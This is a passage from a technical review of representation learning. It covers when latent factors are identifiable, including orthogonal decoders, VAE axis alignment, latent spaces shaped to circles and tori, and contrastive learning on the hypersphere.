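with the rows separated by a semicolon. The off-diagonal entries of 1.5 reveal the mixing, and the scale-free penalty rises from zero to ln(2.5/2), or about 0.22. At r = 1 the original columns both have length one, the off-diagonal entries stay at zero, and neither penalty detects anything.

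A penalty on JᵀJ can therefore detect rotated axes only where the columns of J differ in length. For the polar decoder, they differ everywhere except on the circle r = 1, so an average over many radii would reveal the rotation. For an isometric decoder, the columns have equal length everywhere, so the penalty cannot detect a rotation. For the disc with varying brightness, horizontal and vertical movement change the picture by equal amounts at every position and brightness, so an orthogonality penalty can separate brightness from position but cannot identify the horizontal and vertical axes.

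### Removing the last rotation

Isometry still rules out most of the ambiguity, including the swirl from the previous section, since two isometric decoders of the same data can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, compare isometry to the rigidity of a solid, and volume preservation to the incompressibility of a fluid, which can still be stirred. Preserving volume is far too weak a constraint. In three or more dimensions, a volume-preserving map can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other list of the same length, and the researchers prove that false solutions remain even when the distribution of the sources is known.

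Removing the leftover rotation and giving each coordinate its own meaning requires using the distribution of the states. Suppose the disc's horizontal and vertical positions are independent and evenly spread, so that the latent vectors fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on a corner. When the first new coordinate is at its maximum, the second can only take its middle value, so the two are no longer independent.

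The distribution of each new coordinate is also closer to a Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, which measures the weight of a distribution's tails and is zero for a Gaussian, is −1.2 for an evenly spread coordinate and −0.6 for an equal mixture of two such coordinates. Linear ICA finds the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, which here are parallel to the sides of the square. It would not work on a round Gaussian cloud, because the data would be equally Gaussian in every direction.

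Horan and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their method finds each picture's nearest neighbours, fits a flat patch to every neighbourhood, and joins the patches into one map by solving an eigenvector problem. If the states map isometrically to pictures, the result recovers the states up to a linear transformation, which ICA then removes. Horan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the method recovers each factor, up to reordering and rescaling. The isometry condition can hold either for the factors themselves or for coordinates made by rescaling each factor and then mixing them linearly.

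The researchers tested the method on 3,000 pictures of a white square moving over a black background, and it recovered the square's horizontal and vertical positions. They also tested it on eight collections of realistic images, each varying in two known factors. For pictures of cats that vary in fur colour and pose, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder designed to favour low-dimensional latent spaces. The method took about seven seconds per collection, while training an autoencoder took over an hour. The method does not produce a decoder, so the researchers trained an autoencoder to reproduce the recovered coordinates and generate the pictures from them.

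The conditions were favourable because the researchers took their factors from the main directions of variation inside an image generator, sampled them evenly and independently, and used 3,000 pictures to cover only two dimensions. They acknowledge that noise can cause errors in such methods when the samples are sparser, and that collections of millions of images may need special approximations.

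### Orthogonal decoders and the impossibility result

Many factors have effects that vary in strength, so a guarantee for orthogonal decoders would be more useful than one for isometric decoders. Simon and colleagues offer one, defining a concept as a factor whose effect on the data is perpendicular to the effects of all the others. According to their Proposition 1, if the factors are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian, any two models in their class that generate the same data have the same factors, up to order and a rescaling of each. They present this as a direct challenge to the accepted result that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible.

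Besides perpendicular columns, the proposition assumes three things about the decoders:

- **They are invertible and real-analytic.** The behaviour of a real-analytic function in any small region determines it everywhere on a connected domain.
- **They are regular up to the edges.** Replace each factor by its percentile, so that the factors fill a cube. Apart from a possible rotation, the decoder must extend smoothly to the faces of the cube, without any direction of change dying out there.
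- **They have no purely joint variation.** At each data point, some rotation turns the column directions of one decoder into those of another. If moving the latent coordinates one at a time leaves this rotation unchanged to every order, moving several together must leave it unchanged too.

The proof uses the map from one decoder's cube to the other's. Because this map is well behaved up to the boundary, it sends faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. Along each edge, the column directions of the two decoders must therefore match, up to order and sign. Each corner has one edge in every coordinate direction, so near a corner the match holds when any single coordinate varies. The condition on joint variation extends this to several coordinates at once, and analyticity then extends it from near the corner to the whole cube. The normalisation of the factors may still leave a constant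 rotation, which independence removes as in linear ICA.

None of this contradicts the impossibility result, which Locatello and colleagues proved for unrestricted decoders. The false solutions in their proof generally need a decoder whose columns are not perpendicular, and Simon and colleagues exclude such decoders from the start. Horan and colleagues, whose theorem has the same logical form, say that it does not contradict the impossibility theorems. "Without compromises" in the title of the 2026 paper seems too strong for a result with this many conditions, although orthogonality may well be a good assumption.

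In earlier work, Buchholz and colleagues studied the same orthogonal decoders with independent factors, but only conjectured that the factors are identifiable in typical cases. They proved full identifiability for conformal decoders, which preserve angles and stretch all directions equally at any one point. For orthogonal decoders, they proved a local version. A decoder cannot be gradually deformed if it must stay orthogonal, generate the same data and remain unchanged near the edges of the latent space. This excludes the swirl, but not false solutions that no gradual deformation can reach.

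They also constructed false solutions from polar coordinates. For example, if the data form a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, we can generate them by drawing x and y independently or by drawing a radius and an angle independently. Both descriptions have perpendicular columns. Rescaling each coordinate can make all four factors evenly spread, so a rule against Gaussian factors excludes neither description. Buchholz and colleagues point out that, in general, orthogonal decoders require excluding Gaussian data, not just Gaussian factors.

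This counterexample does not contradict Proposition 1, because it violates the proposition's condition on the edges. At radius zero every angle gives the same point, and angles of 0 and 360 degrees coincide, so the polar decoder does not extend properly to the closed cube. Buchholz and colleagues had noted the same defect in their construction and considered such cases exceptional. But the x and y description also fails the condition, because a Gaussian coordinate goes to infinity at the edge of the cube. The condition requires bounded data, so Proposition 1 does not cover linear mixtures of unbounded sources, although ordinary ICA can separate many of them. This hardly matters for pictures, since pixel values are bounded.

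The condition on joint variation is more troubling. It rules out a second decoder whose column directions match those of the first along every edge of the cube and differ only in the interior. A proof from orthogonality alone would have to show that no such decoder generates the same data. Simon and colleagues instead exclude it by assumption, arguing that an effect belonging to several factors jointly, but to none individually, would violate the idea of separate mechanisms. That may be a reasonable definition of a factor, but the condition compares pairs of decoders, so it is difficult to check on one trained model, and the penalty in their experiments enforces only perpendicular columns. Proposition 1 is consistent with the earlier results but does not settle the conjecture of Buchholz and colleagues.

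Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on synthetic data, half of them with the orthogonality penalty. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but the models trained with the penalty recovered the factors much better, often almost perfectly, while the others consistently failed. The decoders that generated the data were orthogonal by construction, so the experiments support the method where its central assumption holds, but they are not evidence that natural images satisfy that assumption.

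Instead of independence, Proposition 2 requires that the factors be bounded and that every combination of their values can occur. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a ball on a rectangular field. Cartesian and polar coordinates both have perpendicular columns, but only the Cartesian ones can take all combinations of values, because the largest distances from a fixed point occur only towards the corners. If the ball stayed in a quarter of a ring, with distances from 1 to 2 and angles from 0 to 90 degrees, the same rule would give polar coordinates. The "true" factors therefore depend on the region the data fill, and may not match the factors a person would name.

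### Why variational autoencoders sometimes align their axes

Single coordinates in ordinary VAEs sometimes track single factors, even though these models have no orthogonality penalty. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to the noise in the encoder. For each picture, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent coordinate. The model adds independent Gaussian noise with these variances to the means before decoding, and a term in the loss penalizes small variances.

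Noise with variance σ₁² in the first coordinate and σ₂² in the second adds an expected squared error of about

σ₁²‖c₁‖² + σ₂²‖c₂‖².

Suppose the penalty on precision holds the product σ₁²σ₂² at 1. The error is then smallest when the coordinate with the larger effect gets less noise, and this minimum is 2‖c₁‖‖c₂‖. For the polar decoder at r = 2, it is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. After the 45-degree turn, both columns have length √2.5 and the minimum rises to 5. At r = 1, it is 2 with either set of axes. The unmixed axes therefore give a smaller error exactly where they would give a smaller orthogonality penalty. Both results hold because turning the axes leaves the area spanned by the columns unchanged, and the product of their lengths is smallest when they are perpendicular.

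Rolínek and colleagues call this an accident because they assume designers gave each coordinate its own variance for computational convenience. If the encoder could also correlate the noise between coordinates, every rotation of the latent space would give the same loss. They tested this on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, using a measure of non-orthogonality on which zero is perfect. A VAE variant with separate variances scored 0.76. Allowing correlated noise worsened the score to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder.

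Simon and colleagues later made a similar change, replacing the simple noise distribution with a flexible one. On 3DShapes, a collection of rendered objects, a score for how close each coordinate comes to tracking a single factor fell from 0.53 to 0.18, averaged over ten seeds. The flexible distribution may have changed training in other ways too, but the results of both experiments agree. Simon and colleagues add that normalizing flows are also trained to make coordinates independent, yet their coordinates usually mix several factors, so independence alone does not explain the alignment.

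The mechanism is unreliable, though. The proof of Rolínek and colleagues approximates the decoder by a linear map near each picture, and assumes that the model encodes some coordinates precisely and fills the rest with noise. Even then, the noise selects perpendicular directions with unequal effects, much as principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance. If two factors have equally strong effects, the noise does not favour their axes over others, and if their effects are not perpendicular, it favours the wrong axes. In the tests of Horan and colleagues on realistic images, the ordinary autoencoders, including a VAE, did no better than PCA.

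### Defining factors by what they change

Requiring factors to have perpendicular effects is one way to define them without mentioning their distribution. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, propose a family of such definitions, in which factors are independent if they act on the data in suitably separate ways. These definitions are unaffected by collecting more pictures of some states than of others, or by making the factors correlated, provided that no states disappear. The researchers point out that mechanistic independence, unlike statistical independence, has no universal notion, and they treat perpendicular Jacobian columns as one case among several.

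Their strictest criterion requires that no pixel respond to two factors. Suppose a picture contains two identical discs, one confined to the left half and the other to the right. The discs' four position coordinates change the picture equally strongly and in perpendicular directions. An orthogonality penalty would therefore also accept a coordinate that moves both discs to the right and another that moves them in opposite directions. The strictest criterion excludes this pair because each coordinate changes pixels in both halves.

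Matthes and colleagues prove that if the true factors affect separate pixels and cannot be split further in the same way, any learned decoder with the same number of separate factors must recover them. Here each factor is a disc's two-dimensional position. Moving a disc horizontally changes many of the same edge pixels as moving it vertically, so the theorem guarantees that each disc has its own block of coordinates but does not determine the coordinates within a block. The proof establishes the match near each state, then extends it to the whole latent space under conditions that hold, for example, when the possible states form a convex region.

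A weaker criterion lets two factors affect some of the same pixels, provided that neither factor's set of affected pixels contains the other's. This allows for partial occlusion, shadows and reflections, but the guarantee also assumes that the learned Jacobian has no more nonzero entries than the true one, and that the factors' effects on a pixel do not cancel when the factors are mixed. Other criteria in the family use sparsity or higher derivatives.

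The criteria can give different results for the same picture. If a room light brightens every pixel equally, the pixels that change when a disc moves are a subset of those that change with the light, so even the weaker criterion fails. The two effects are still perpendicular, because moving the disc brightens pixels at one edge as much as it darkens them at the other, so an orthogonality penalty can separate them.

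## Matching the shape of the latent space to the shape of the states

The guarantee of Simon and colleagues does not cover polar coordinates, partly because angles of 0 and 360 degrees give the same point. Many ordinary states wrap around in the same way. Suppose the pictures show, instead of a disc, a white arrow that can vary in size and point in any direction. Its sizes form an interval, from smallest to largest, while its orientations form a circle, because an arrow that keeps turning comes back to where it started. Topology studies the properties a shape keeps when it is stretched or bent without tearing or gluing. An interval and a circle have different topologies, because turning an interval into a circle requires gluing its ends together.

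Suppose a latent space represents orientation with one straight coordinate from 0 to 360. Arrows at 1 and 359 degrees are only 2 degrees apart and look almost identical, but their latent values differ by 358. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) notes that compressing a circle to one angular number separates nearby points.

A single straight coordinate must either jump somewhere or give different orientations the same latent value. Moving the cut only changes where the jump happens. Without a jump, the coordinate has to climb from its lowest value to its highest and come back down as the arrow makes a full turn, so it passes every value in between at least twice.

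The pair (cos θ, sin θ) places arrows at 1 and 359 degrees only 0.035 apart, and the angle between two latent vectors equals the turn between the two arrows, up to 180 degrees. But it uses two coordinates for one factor, and the data fill only a thin ring in the plane. *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (De Haan, 2018) describes this trade-off in general. If a latent space of about the same dimension as the data cannot contain the data's shape, the encoder must be discontinuous. A sufficiently larger space contains the shape but has low-density areas. The middle of the arrow's ring is one such area, and the decoder's output there is arbitrary because training never used latent vectors from it.

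### Latent coordinates that wrap around

An early design is the toroidal autoencoder of Mikulski and Duda (2019), in *Toroidal AutoEncoder*. Its encoder outputs pairs of numbers (x, y), and the training loss converts each pair into a radius r and an angle φ. Two regularisers then shape them:

- **Radius.** For each batch of pictures, the method sorts the radii and compares them with evenly spaced quantiles of a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Penalising the squared differences keeps the pairs near a circle of radius one.
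- **Angle.** The method sorts the angles and adds up the squared gaps between neighbours, including the gap from the last angle back round to the first. The gaps always total 360 degrees, so the sum is smallest when they are equal. Four pictures at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees give 109,200, and four at 0, 90, 180 and 270 give 32,400.

The decoder receives the pairs (x, y), not the angles, so its input doesn't jump where an angle wraps around. One pair gives a circle. Mikulski and Duda used three pairs, which together give a three-dimensional torus.

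The angle regulariser spreads pictures around each circle whether or not the data contain anything circular. Mikulski and Duda trained on ordinary handwritten digits and left recognising an object's rotation for later work, so they showed how to make a circular latent space but not that its angles matched a circular state. They also attached a classifier, trained on digit labels, to the angles, although they say the autoencoder works without it. They acknowledge that the method leaves correlations between the angles and gaps in the torus, where the decoder produces nothing sensible.

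Variational autoencoders have a further problem with circles. Their loss includes a penalty that pulls the latent vectors towards a prior, usually the standard Gaussian, which is densest at the origin. Van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* that such a model may arrange a periodic factor in a ring by itself, but that the prior pulls the ring inwards. A ring of radius r adds r²/2 to the penalty for every picture, and raising the penalty's weight, β, eventually collapses the ring. Setting β to zero keeps the ring but removes all the regularisation.

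They solve this by giving each factor a prior of the right shape, such as a Gaussian wrapped around a circle for orientation and a bounded distribution for size. The penalty is then a sum with one term per factor, so designers can combine shapes freely. A circle and an interval make a cylinder, and two circles make a torus. The framework also handles symmetries. If a plain rectangle replaces the arrow, orientations of 0 and 180 degrees give the same picture, so the decoder should receive only quantities that are the same at both angles, such as cos 2θ and sin 2θ. On three synthetic shapes and on rotated and shifted digits, van Hulst and colleagues report that models with the matching shape beat the Gaussian baseline in reconstruction and in the quality of generated data at every practically relevant β.

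Even when the latent space has the right shape, training can fail to find the right map. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) describes encoders for pictures of a rotating L-shaped block. A network maps each picture to a point in the plane, and the encoder then scales that point to length one, which places it on a circle. Before scaling, a full turn of the block should trace a loop that goes once around the origin. With some seeds, the loop settled into a figure of eight instead, and the positions on the circle jumped. This defect is hard to undo gradually because changing how many times a loop winds around the origin requires moving it across the origin, where direction is undefined.

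### Building the rotation into the decoder

A circular latent coordinate can still represent something other than orientation. Bepler, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *Explicitly disentangling image content from translation and rotation with spatial-VAE*, ruled this out by changing the decoder. Their decoder draws one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's position x, measured from the centre of the picture, and a vector z that describes the content, and returns the brightness there. Before the decoder receives the position, the model rotates it by a latent angle θ and shifts it by a latent offset Δx:

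brightness at x = g(x R(θ) + Δx, z),

where R(θ) is a rotation matrix. The angle has no other route to the output, so all it can do is rotate the picture. Training needs no orientation labels, because the reconstruction error shows the encoder which way to adjust θ.

The constraint does not prevent z from also encoding some of the rotation. In the experiments with two content coordinates, z did not do so. On rotated digits, z encoded the style of the digit and θ encoded its orientation. The zero point of θ is also arbitrary, as it was for the circles of Todd and colleagues.

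Bepler and colleagues considered distributions that wrap around the circle, but chose an ordinary Gaussian for θ because it was easier to compute with. The rotation matrix treats 359 and −1 degrees as the same, so the decoder's output doesn't jump where the angle wraps around. But the encoder still outputs a number on a line, so its output must jump somewhere if the objects can point in any direction. The paper's rotated digits hardly tested this, because the rotations came from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 45 degrees, which put about 99.7% of the digits within 135 degrees of upright.

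In *Latent mechanisms of polarization switching from in situ electron microscopy observations* (2020), Ignatans, Ziatdinov and colleagues applied a version of this design, the rotationally invariant variational autoencoder, to a real material. They filmed barium titanate under a changing voltage. The material divides into domains, each with a single direction of electrical polarisation, and the walls between domains move as the voltage changes. The model encoded each small window of an image into five latents: an angle, two offsets and two free coordinates.

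With windows 8 pixels wide, the angle and offsets recorded the orientation and position of a wall, and the free coordinates described little beyond slight changes in its curvature. With windows 24 pixels wide, the free coordinates captured double and triple domains, but parts of the latent space decoded to faint, overlapping structures that cannot physically occur. The distribution of the angles over time also showed hysteresis, meaning it depended on past as well as present voltage.

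Ignatans and colleagues call the analysis unsupervised and free of ad hoc assumptions about the physics of the process, but this is only partly true of the autoencoder. Another network had already marked the walls in its input images, and that network had learned from hand-labelled examples. Treating rotated domains as equivalent is also an assumption about the physics, though a well-founded one.

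### FactoMap: a lattice with the right distances

Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, argue that matching the topology of the states is not enough. They consider a coloured object on a black background that varies in hue, which is circular, and in size. Changing the hue alters every pixel the object covers, so its effect on the image is proportional to the square root of the object's area, and therefore to its width s. Changing the size alters only a band along the edge, so its effect is proportional to √s. Doubling the object's width therefore doubles the effect of hue but multiplies the effect of size by only about 1.4.

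As with the disc of varying brightness, an isometric decoder therefore cannot have the two factors as its coordinates, but an orthogonal one can if their effects are perpendicular. In the pictures that Gupta and colleagues generated, the strength of the colour varied with the hue, so the effects were not perpendicular.

The proposed shape is a cone with its tip cut off. Hue varies around the cone and size varies along its length, with the circumference growing as size increases. A cylinder has the same topology, but its circumference is the same along its whole length.

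Their method, FactoMap, has no neural encoder or decoder. It adapts the self-organising map, an older technique, and stores a prototype picture at each site of a lattice with 40 rows and 20 columns. The designer supplies the distances between sites. Training repeats three steps:

1. For each picture, find the site whose prototype differs least from it, pixel by pixel.
2. Move all the prototypes towards the picture, each with weight exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance on the lattice from its site to the best-matching one.
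3. Shrink σ slightly.

At first σ is half the width of the lattice, so most prototypes move together. By the end σ has shrunk to 2, which gives a site 2 units away a weight of 0.61 and a site 6 units away a weight of 0.01. Neighbouring sites therefore end up with similar pictures. A new picture's two coordinates are the row and column of its best match. The method never uses a picture's true hue or size.

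With hue alone, an open line of 40 sites put two adjacent hues at opposite ends, 39 steps apart, while a ring put them 1 step apart. With both factors, the cone gave the best results. The cylinder scored lower than a flat grid, 0.55 against 0.68, on how far each coordinate carries information about a single factor, even though only the cylinder has the right topology. But the comparison may not isolate the effect of shape. The cone's rings are about 55 to 111 units long, so if sites on the cylinder are one unit apart, the same final σ spreads each update over more of the cylinder's sites than of the cone's. Gupta and colleagues note that the distances and the schedule for σ have to be set together.

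They also compared FactoMap with a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight on the penalty for departing from its prior. The best single coordinate in FactoMap captured 89% of the information about hue, against 67% in the β-VAE. For size, the β-VAE did better, with 87% against 78%. The β-VAE's main hue coordinate showed the fold described above. Its highest and lowest values were at roughly opposite hues, and it passed through the values in between on both sides of the hue circle.

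However, the β-VAE had spread hue over two coordinates, the number needed to represent a circle as (cos, sin), and a linear classifier could identify ranges of hue from its latent vectors with a score of 0.95. The β-VAE may have represented the circle reasonably well without giving it an axis of its own. This is a failure under a measure that requires one coordinate per factor, while FactoMap's ring counts as one coordinate because the designer supplied it as a ring.

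There is no direct comparison for orientation, because Gupta and colleagues scored only the β-VAE on pairs of dSprites factors. When size and orientation varied, one latent coordinate was active, and it encoded size. A linear readout of the two factors scored 0.51, compared with 0.996 for horizontal and vertical position. The size and orientation test used only 240 pictures, and the researchers treat these scores as qualitative. Orientation in dSprites is also an awkward factor because no single ring fits all three shapes. A square looks the same after a rotation of 90 degrees, an ellipse after 180 and a heart only after 360.

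So far FactoMap handles two factors, and the researchers leave additional factors to future work. Adding them may be hard because each one multiplies the number of prototypes in the lattice. Horizontal and vertical position, with 20 sites each, would raise the number from 800 to 320,000, and each prototype consists of 12,288 numbers.

### Units that respond to one region

Each head-direction cell in the brain fires when an animal faces within one range of directions. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) takes these cells as a model for artificial networks. Its regulariser, COH, favours latent units that each respond to one connected region of states. The designer does not have to specify a shape.

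They write the activations as a matrix M without negative entries, with a row rᵢ for each picture and a column cⱼ for each unit. Picture i then gives unit j the weight

wᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ² / (Mᵢ₁² + Mᵢ₂² + …),

so its weights add up to 1. The weighted average of the columns, φ(rᵢ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ, is the centre of the units that respond to that picture, and their spread is

Var(rᵢ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖cⱼ − φ(rᵢ)‖².

Swapping rows and columns gives the centre ψ(cⱼ) and the spread of the pictures that activate unit j. The matrix is ε-local if no spread exceeds ε. A second condition, covering, requires each picture to lie near the centres of the units that respond to it:

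Cov(rᵢ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖rᵢ − ψ(cⱼ)‖² ≤ ε,

and likewise for each unit. A matrix that meets both conditions is ε-coherent. Gaukstad and colleagues prove that if the maps to the centres do not increase distances, the cloud of pictures and the cloud of units have the same topology apart from details smaller than about √ε. If the pictures form a circle, so do the units. COH penalises the largest spreads and covering errors, after dividing the distances by their average.

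Sparsity, the usual way to encourage interpretable units, limits how many pictures activate a unit but not which ones. Suppose the latent vectors of the arrow pictures lie on a circle of radius one. One unit responds equally to all orientations from 0 to 60 degrees, and another responds equally to two 30-degree arcs on opposite sides of the circle. Both respond to a sixth of the pictures, so they are equally sparse. But the spread is about 0.09 for the first unit and 1 for the second, and COH strongly favours the first.

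In a test on rotated pictures of the digit 6, a unit counted as tuned if its activity was concentrated around one angle. The angles were used only for scoring. Averaged over five seeds, 44% of units were tuned in an ordinary autoencoder, compared with 63% with a sparsity penalty and 100% with COH, at almost the same reconstruction error. The COH units were less sparse than those trained for sparsity, with 33% active per picture compared with about 20%.

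With two digits, 3 and 7, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some models kept a separate region for each digit, while others merged both into one circle of angles and lost the digit's identity. Both solutions were coherent, and adding a sparsity penalty to COH reliably produced the separated one. However, the researchers chose between them knowing that there were two digits.

They also applied COH to the token embeddings of a small BERT-style language model, the vectors that represent its 2,000 words. They asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, whether the ten words that most activated each unit shared a category. It found a shared category, such as years, kinship terms or place names, for an average of 87.6 of the 256 units with COH, and for none in a model whose embeddings were merely non-negative. About two thirds of the units with COH still had no recognisable category.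 A second score compared each unit's top words with groups of neighbouring words in an ordinary model. With COH, 77.4 units matched more than half of a group, compared with 1.0 without it. This result is less surprising because COH directly rewards units for responding to neighbouring words.

### Choosing a shape without knowing the states

All these designs except COH require the designer to know the shape of the states in advance. Van Hulst and colleagues assume a known topology, and Gupta and colleagues supply both the lattice and its distances. That requirement is reasonable when the data come from a rotating object or a robot's joints, but much less so when the latent space is meant for discovering states nobody has described.

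A latent space with the wrong shape leaves signs that can be found without labels. If a circle has been cut, some pairs of nearly identical pictures will have distant latent vectors, and searching each picture's nearest neighbours can find them. When Gupta and colleagues trained FactoMap on a flat grid, the prototypes still wrapped around in hue, which suggested that the grid lacked a circular direction. The opposite mistake, bending an interval into a circle, makes the smallest and largest arrows neighbours. A short latent step across the join then causes a large change in the picture, which the pullback metric would detect. However, these signs are easy to misread. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* warns that in a search for anomalies, regions where an autoencoder fails for topological reasons can be mistaken for real anomalies.

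One could also train a model with each of several shapes and compare their errors on new pictures. The results of van Hulst and colleagues suggest that the right shape would often have the lowest error, but this method can only compare shapes that someone thought to try.

Persistent cohomology looks for loops in the data directly. It joins points that lie within a certain distance of each other, fills in the small triangles, and increases the distance step by step. Loops that survive over a wide range of distances are probably real. The method does not show what a loop represents. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) addresses that problem with an algorithm called CIRCOL.

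A scientist gives CIRCOL a dictionary of candidate angles, each with a value at every data point. For each candidate, the algorithm adds up the small changes in angle along the edges around a loop. A candidate that explains the loop makes one full turn, and an irrelevant one returns to its starting value without making a full turn. If θ is the correct angle, 2θ makes two turns, so CIRCOL also computes how much each candidate varies over the whole data set. This measure is four times as large for 2θ as for θ. CIRCOL then selects the candidates with the least total variation that together account for all the loops, and flags any loop that no candidate explains.

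On simulated ethanol molecules, CIRCOL found two loops and matched them to two rotations around chemical bonds from a long list of candidates. In recordings from a mouse's head-direction cells, it matched the loop to the tracked direction of the head. Grande and Meilă then removed the tracked direction and treated the order of seven cells around the circle as unknown. CIRCOL selected the correct order from 360 possibilities, counting rotations and reversals as the same order. The researchers had used the cells' known preferred directions to choose seven that covered the circle, which made the test slightly easier.

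This makes it possible to check for circles before choosing a latent space, at least in data sets of moderate size with clear loops. Grande and Meilă acknowledge that persistent cohomology takes too much computation for very large data sets, that their theory assumes data without noise, and that many meaningful features are not circular. The size of the arrow, for example, forms an interval, which has no loop. Finding a loop also doesn't distinguish a cylinder from a cone with its tip cut off, the difference that mattered for hue and size. And the loop covers only the states that look different in the pictures. A square looks the same after turning 90 degrees, so one trip around its loop is a quarter of a turn.

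## Placing representations on a sphere so that angles are comparable

Anchor angles are angles at the origin, but the theorem of Syrota and colleagues leaves the origin of the latent space free. Designers often fix it by dividing every latent vector by its own length:

z = v / ‖v‖.

All latent vectors then lie on the unit hypersphere, the set of vectors of length one. If they cover the whole sphere, adding the same nonzero vector to each would move nearly all of them off it, so the latent vectors of two trained models can no longer differ by a shift.

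After normalisation, only direction can vary. Suppose an encoder for the disc pictures records the disc's position in the vector's direction and its brightness in the vector's length. Normalising the vectors after training would delete the brightness. If we normalise during training, the decoder at first redraws discs at the wrong brightness, and training to reduce the reconstruction error leads the encoder to record brightness in the direction too.

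This works only if the sphere has enough dimensions for all the factors that vary in the data. Unit vectors with d coordinates have d − 1 degrees of freedom, so representing a disc that varies in horizontal position, vertical position and brightness takes at least four coordinates. The angle between the representations of two pictures combines their differences in position and brightness, in proportions that depend on the training loss.

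### Contrastive training

Contrastive training needs no decoder. It uses positive pairs, such as two random crops of one photograph, and negatives, which are other pictures drawn at random. If f(x) and f(y) are the unit vectors of a positive pair, and x₁, x₂, … are the negatives, the loss for the pair is

−ln [ e^(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( e^(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(f(xᵢ)·f(y)/τ) ) ].

The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in cosine. When τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.51 for a positive pair with a cosine of 0.9 and a single negative with a cosine of 0.7. Moving the negative to a cosine of 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.18. If the vectors were not normalised, lengthening them would lower the loss further without changing any angle. Doubling every length would multiply the inner products by four and reduce the loss from 0.18 to 0.002.

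Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed what this loss favours. As the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus ln M approaches

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E[ ln E e^(f(x⁻)·f(x)/τ) ],

where E stands for an average and x⁻ for a random negative. The term on the left is smallest when both pictures in every positive pair have the same vector, which Wang and Isola call alignment. The term on the right is smallest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly, which they call uniformity, provided that some encoder can achieve this. The loss approaches this limit at a rate of 1/√M.

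The average inner product can't distinguish an even spread from vectors split equally between the north and south poles, because it is zero for both. Wang and Isola therefore average exp(−t‖u − v‖²) over pairs of vectors u and v, and prove that only the even spread minimises this average. On a circle with t = 2, the average is 0.50 for two opposite clusters, 0.26 for four evenly spaced clusters and 0.21 for an even spread.

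In one experiment, encoders were trained to map small photographs to points on a circle. Contrastive training spread the points more evenly than training on class labels did, and it kept positive pairs (two crops of the same photograph) close together. With a finite set of photographs, no encoder can do both perfectly, because if all the crops of each photograph map to a single point, there are gaps between the points for different photographs.

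Alignment and uniformity alone do not make the angles meaningful. Suppose the states cover a globe evenly and the two pictures in each positive pair show exactly the same state. If we twist the globe, turning each line of latitude by a different amount, the two pictures in each pair stay together and the states stay evenly spread. The limiting loss is therefore unchanged, but the angles between states at different latitudes change. Fixing these angles requires pairs that carry information about which different states are close.

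### Recovering the factors up to a rotation or reflection

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that the right kind of pairs is enough. They assume the following:

- **Factors.** The true factors form a unit vector z, and the data cover the hypersphere of such vectors evenly.
- **Pairs.** Given z, the density of its partner z̃ is proportional to e^(κ z·z̃), which is called a von Mises–Fisher distribution. With κ = 10, the density at z itself is e⁵, or about 148 times the density 60 degrees away. The fall-off is the same in every direction and everywhere on the sphere.
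- **Generation.** Different factors never produce the same observation.
- **Training.** A sufficiently flexible, differentiable encoder reaches the minimum of the loss with unlimited negatives, and its temperature or output scale matches κ.

The proof has three steps. First, with unlimited negatives, the loss measures how far the encoder's implied distribution of partners, proportional to e^(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ), is from the true one. Second, the two distributions match at the minimum, so the inner product of any two latent vectors equals the inner product of their true factors, up to a constant scale. Third, a differentiable map that preserves all inner products on a sphere must be a rotation or a reflection, again up to scale.

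If the assumptions hold, an anchor angle of 30 degrees therefore means that the factors of the two pictures are 30 degrees apart. The twisted globe no longer fits, because it would put some common pairs too far apart. Under the pullback metric, two states are close if their pictures differ little, but here they are close if they often appear as a pair. A flickering room light therefore need not dominate the distances, but the choice of pairs determines the geometry.

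Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem on ten-dimensional factors that a random neural network had scrambled. They fitted a linear map from the learned vectors to the true factors and measured the share of variance it explained. With contrastive training, the map explained 99.4% when all the assumptions about the distributions held, close to the 99.7% for a network trained directly on the true factors. A linear map from the raw observations explained 67%. Changing the distribution of the pairs did not lower the share for contrastive training, and replacing the evenly spread factors with normally distributed ones lowered it only to 99.0%.

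In a flat space, a high score on a linear fit would not show that angles are preserved, because the fit can score well even if the learned vectors are a stretched version of the factors. In these tests, however, both the factors and the learned vectors lay on spheres. A linear map that keeps every vector at length one can only rotate or reflect, so the high scores support the claim about angles.

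Recovery fell sharply once the factors were more concentrated than the pairs. If every disc lies within a few pixels of the centre, and the pairing rule allows partners that far apart, a positive pair looks no different from two random pictures, so the loss contains almost no information about which states are close. No encoder can separate two states that give the same picture, however good the pairs are.

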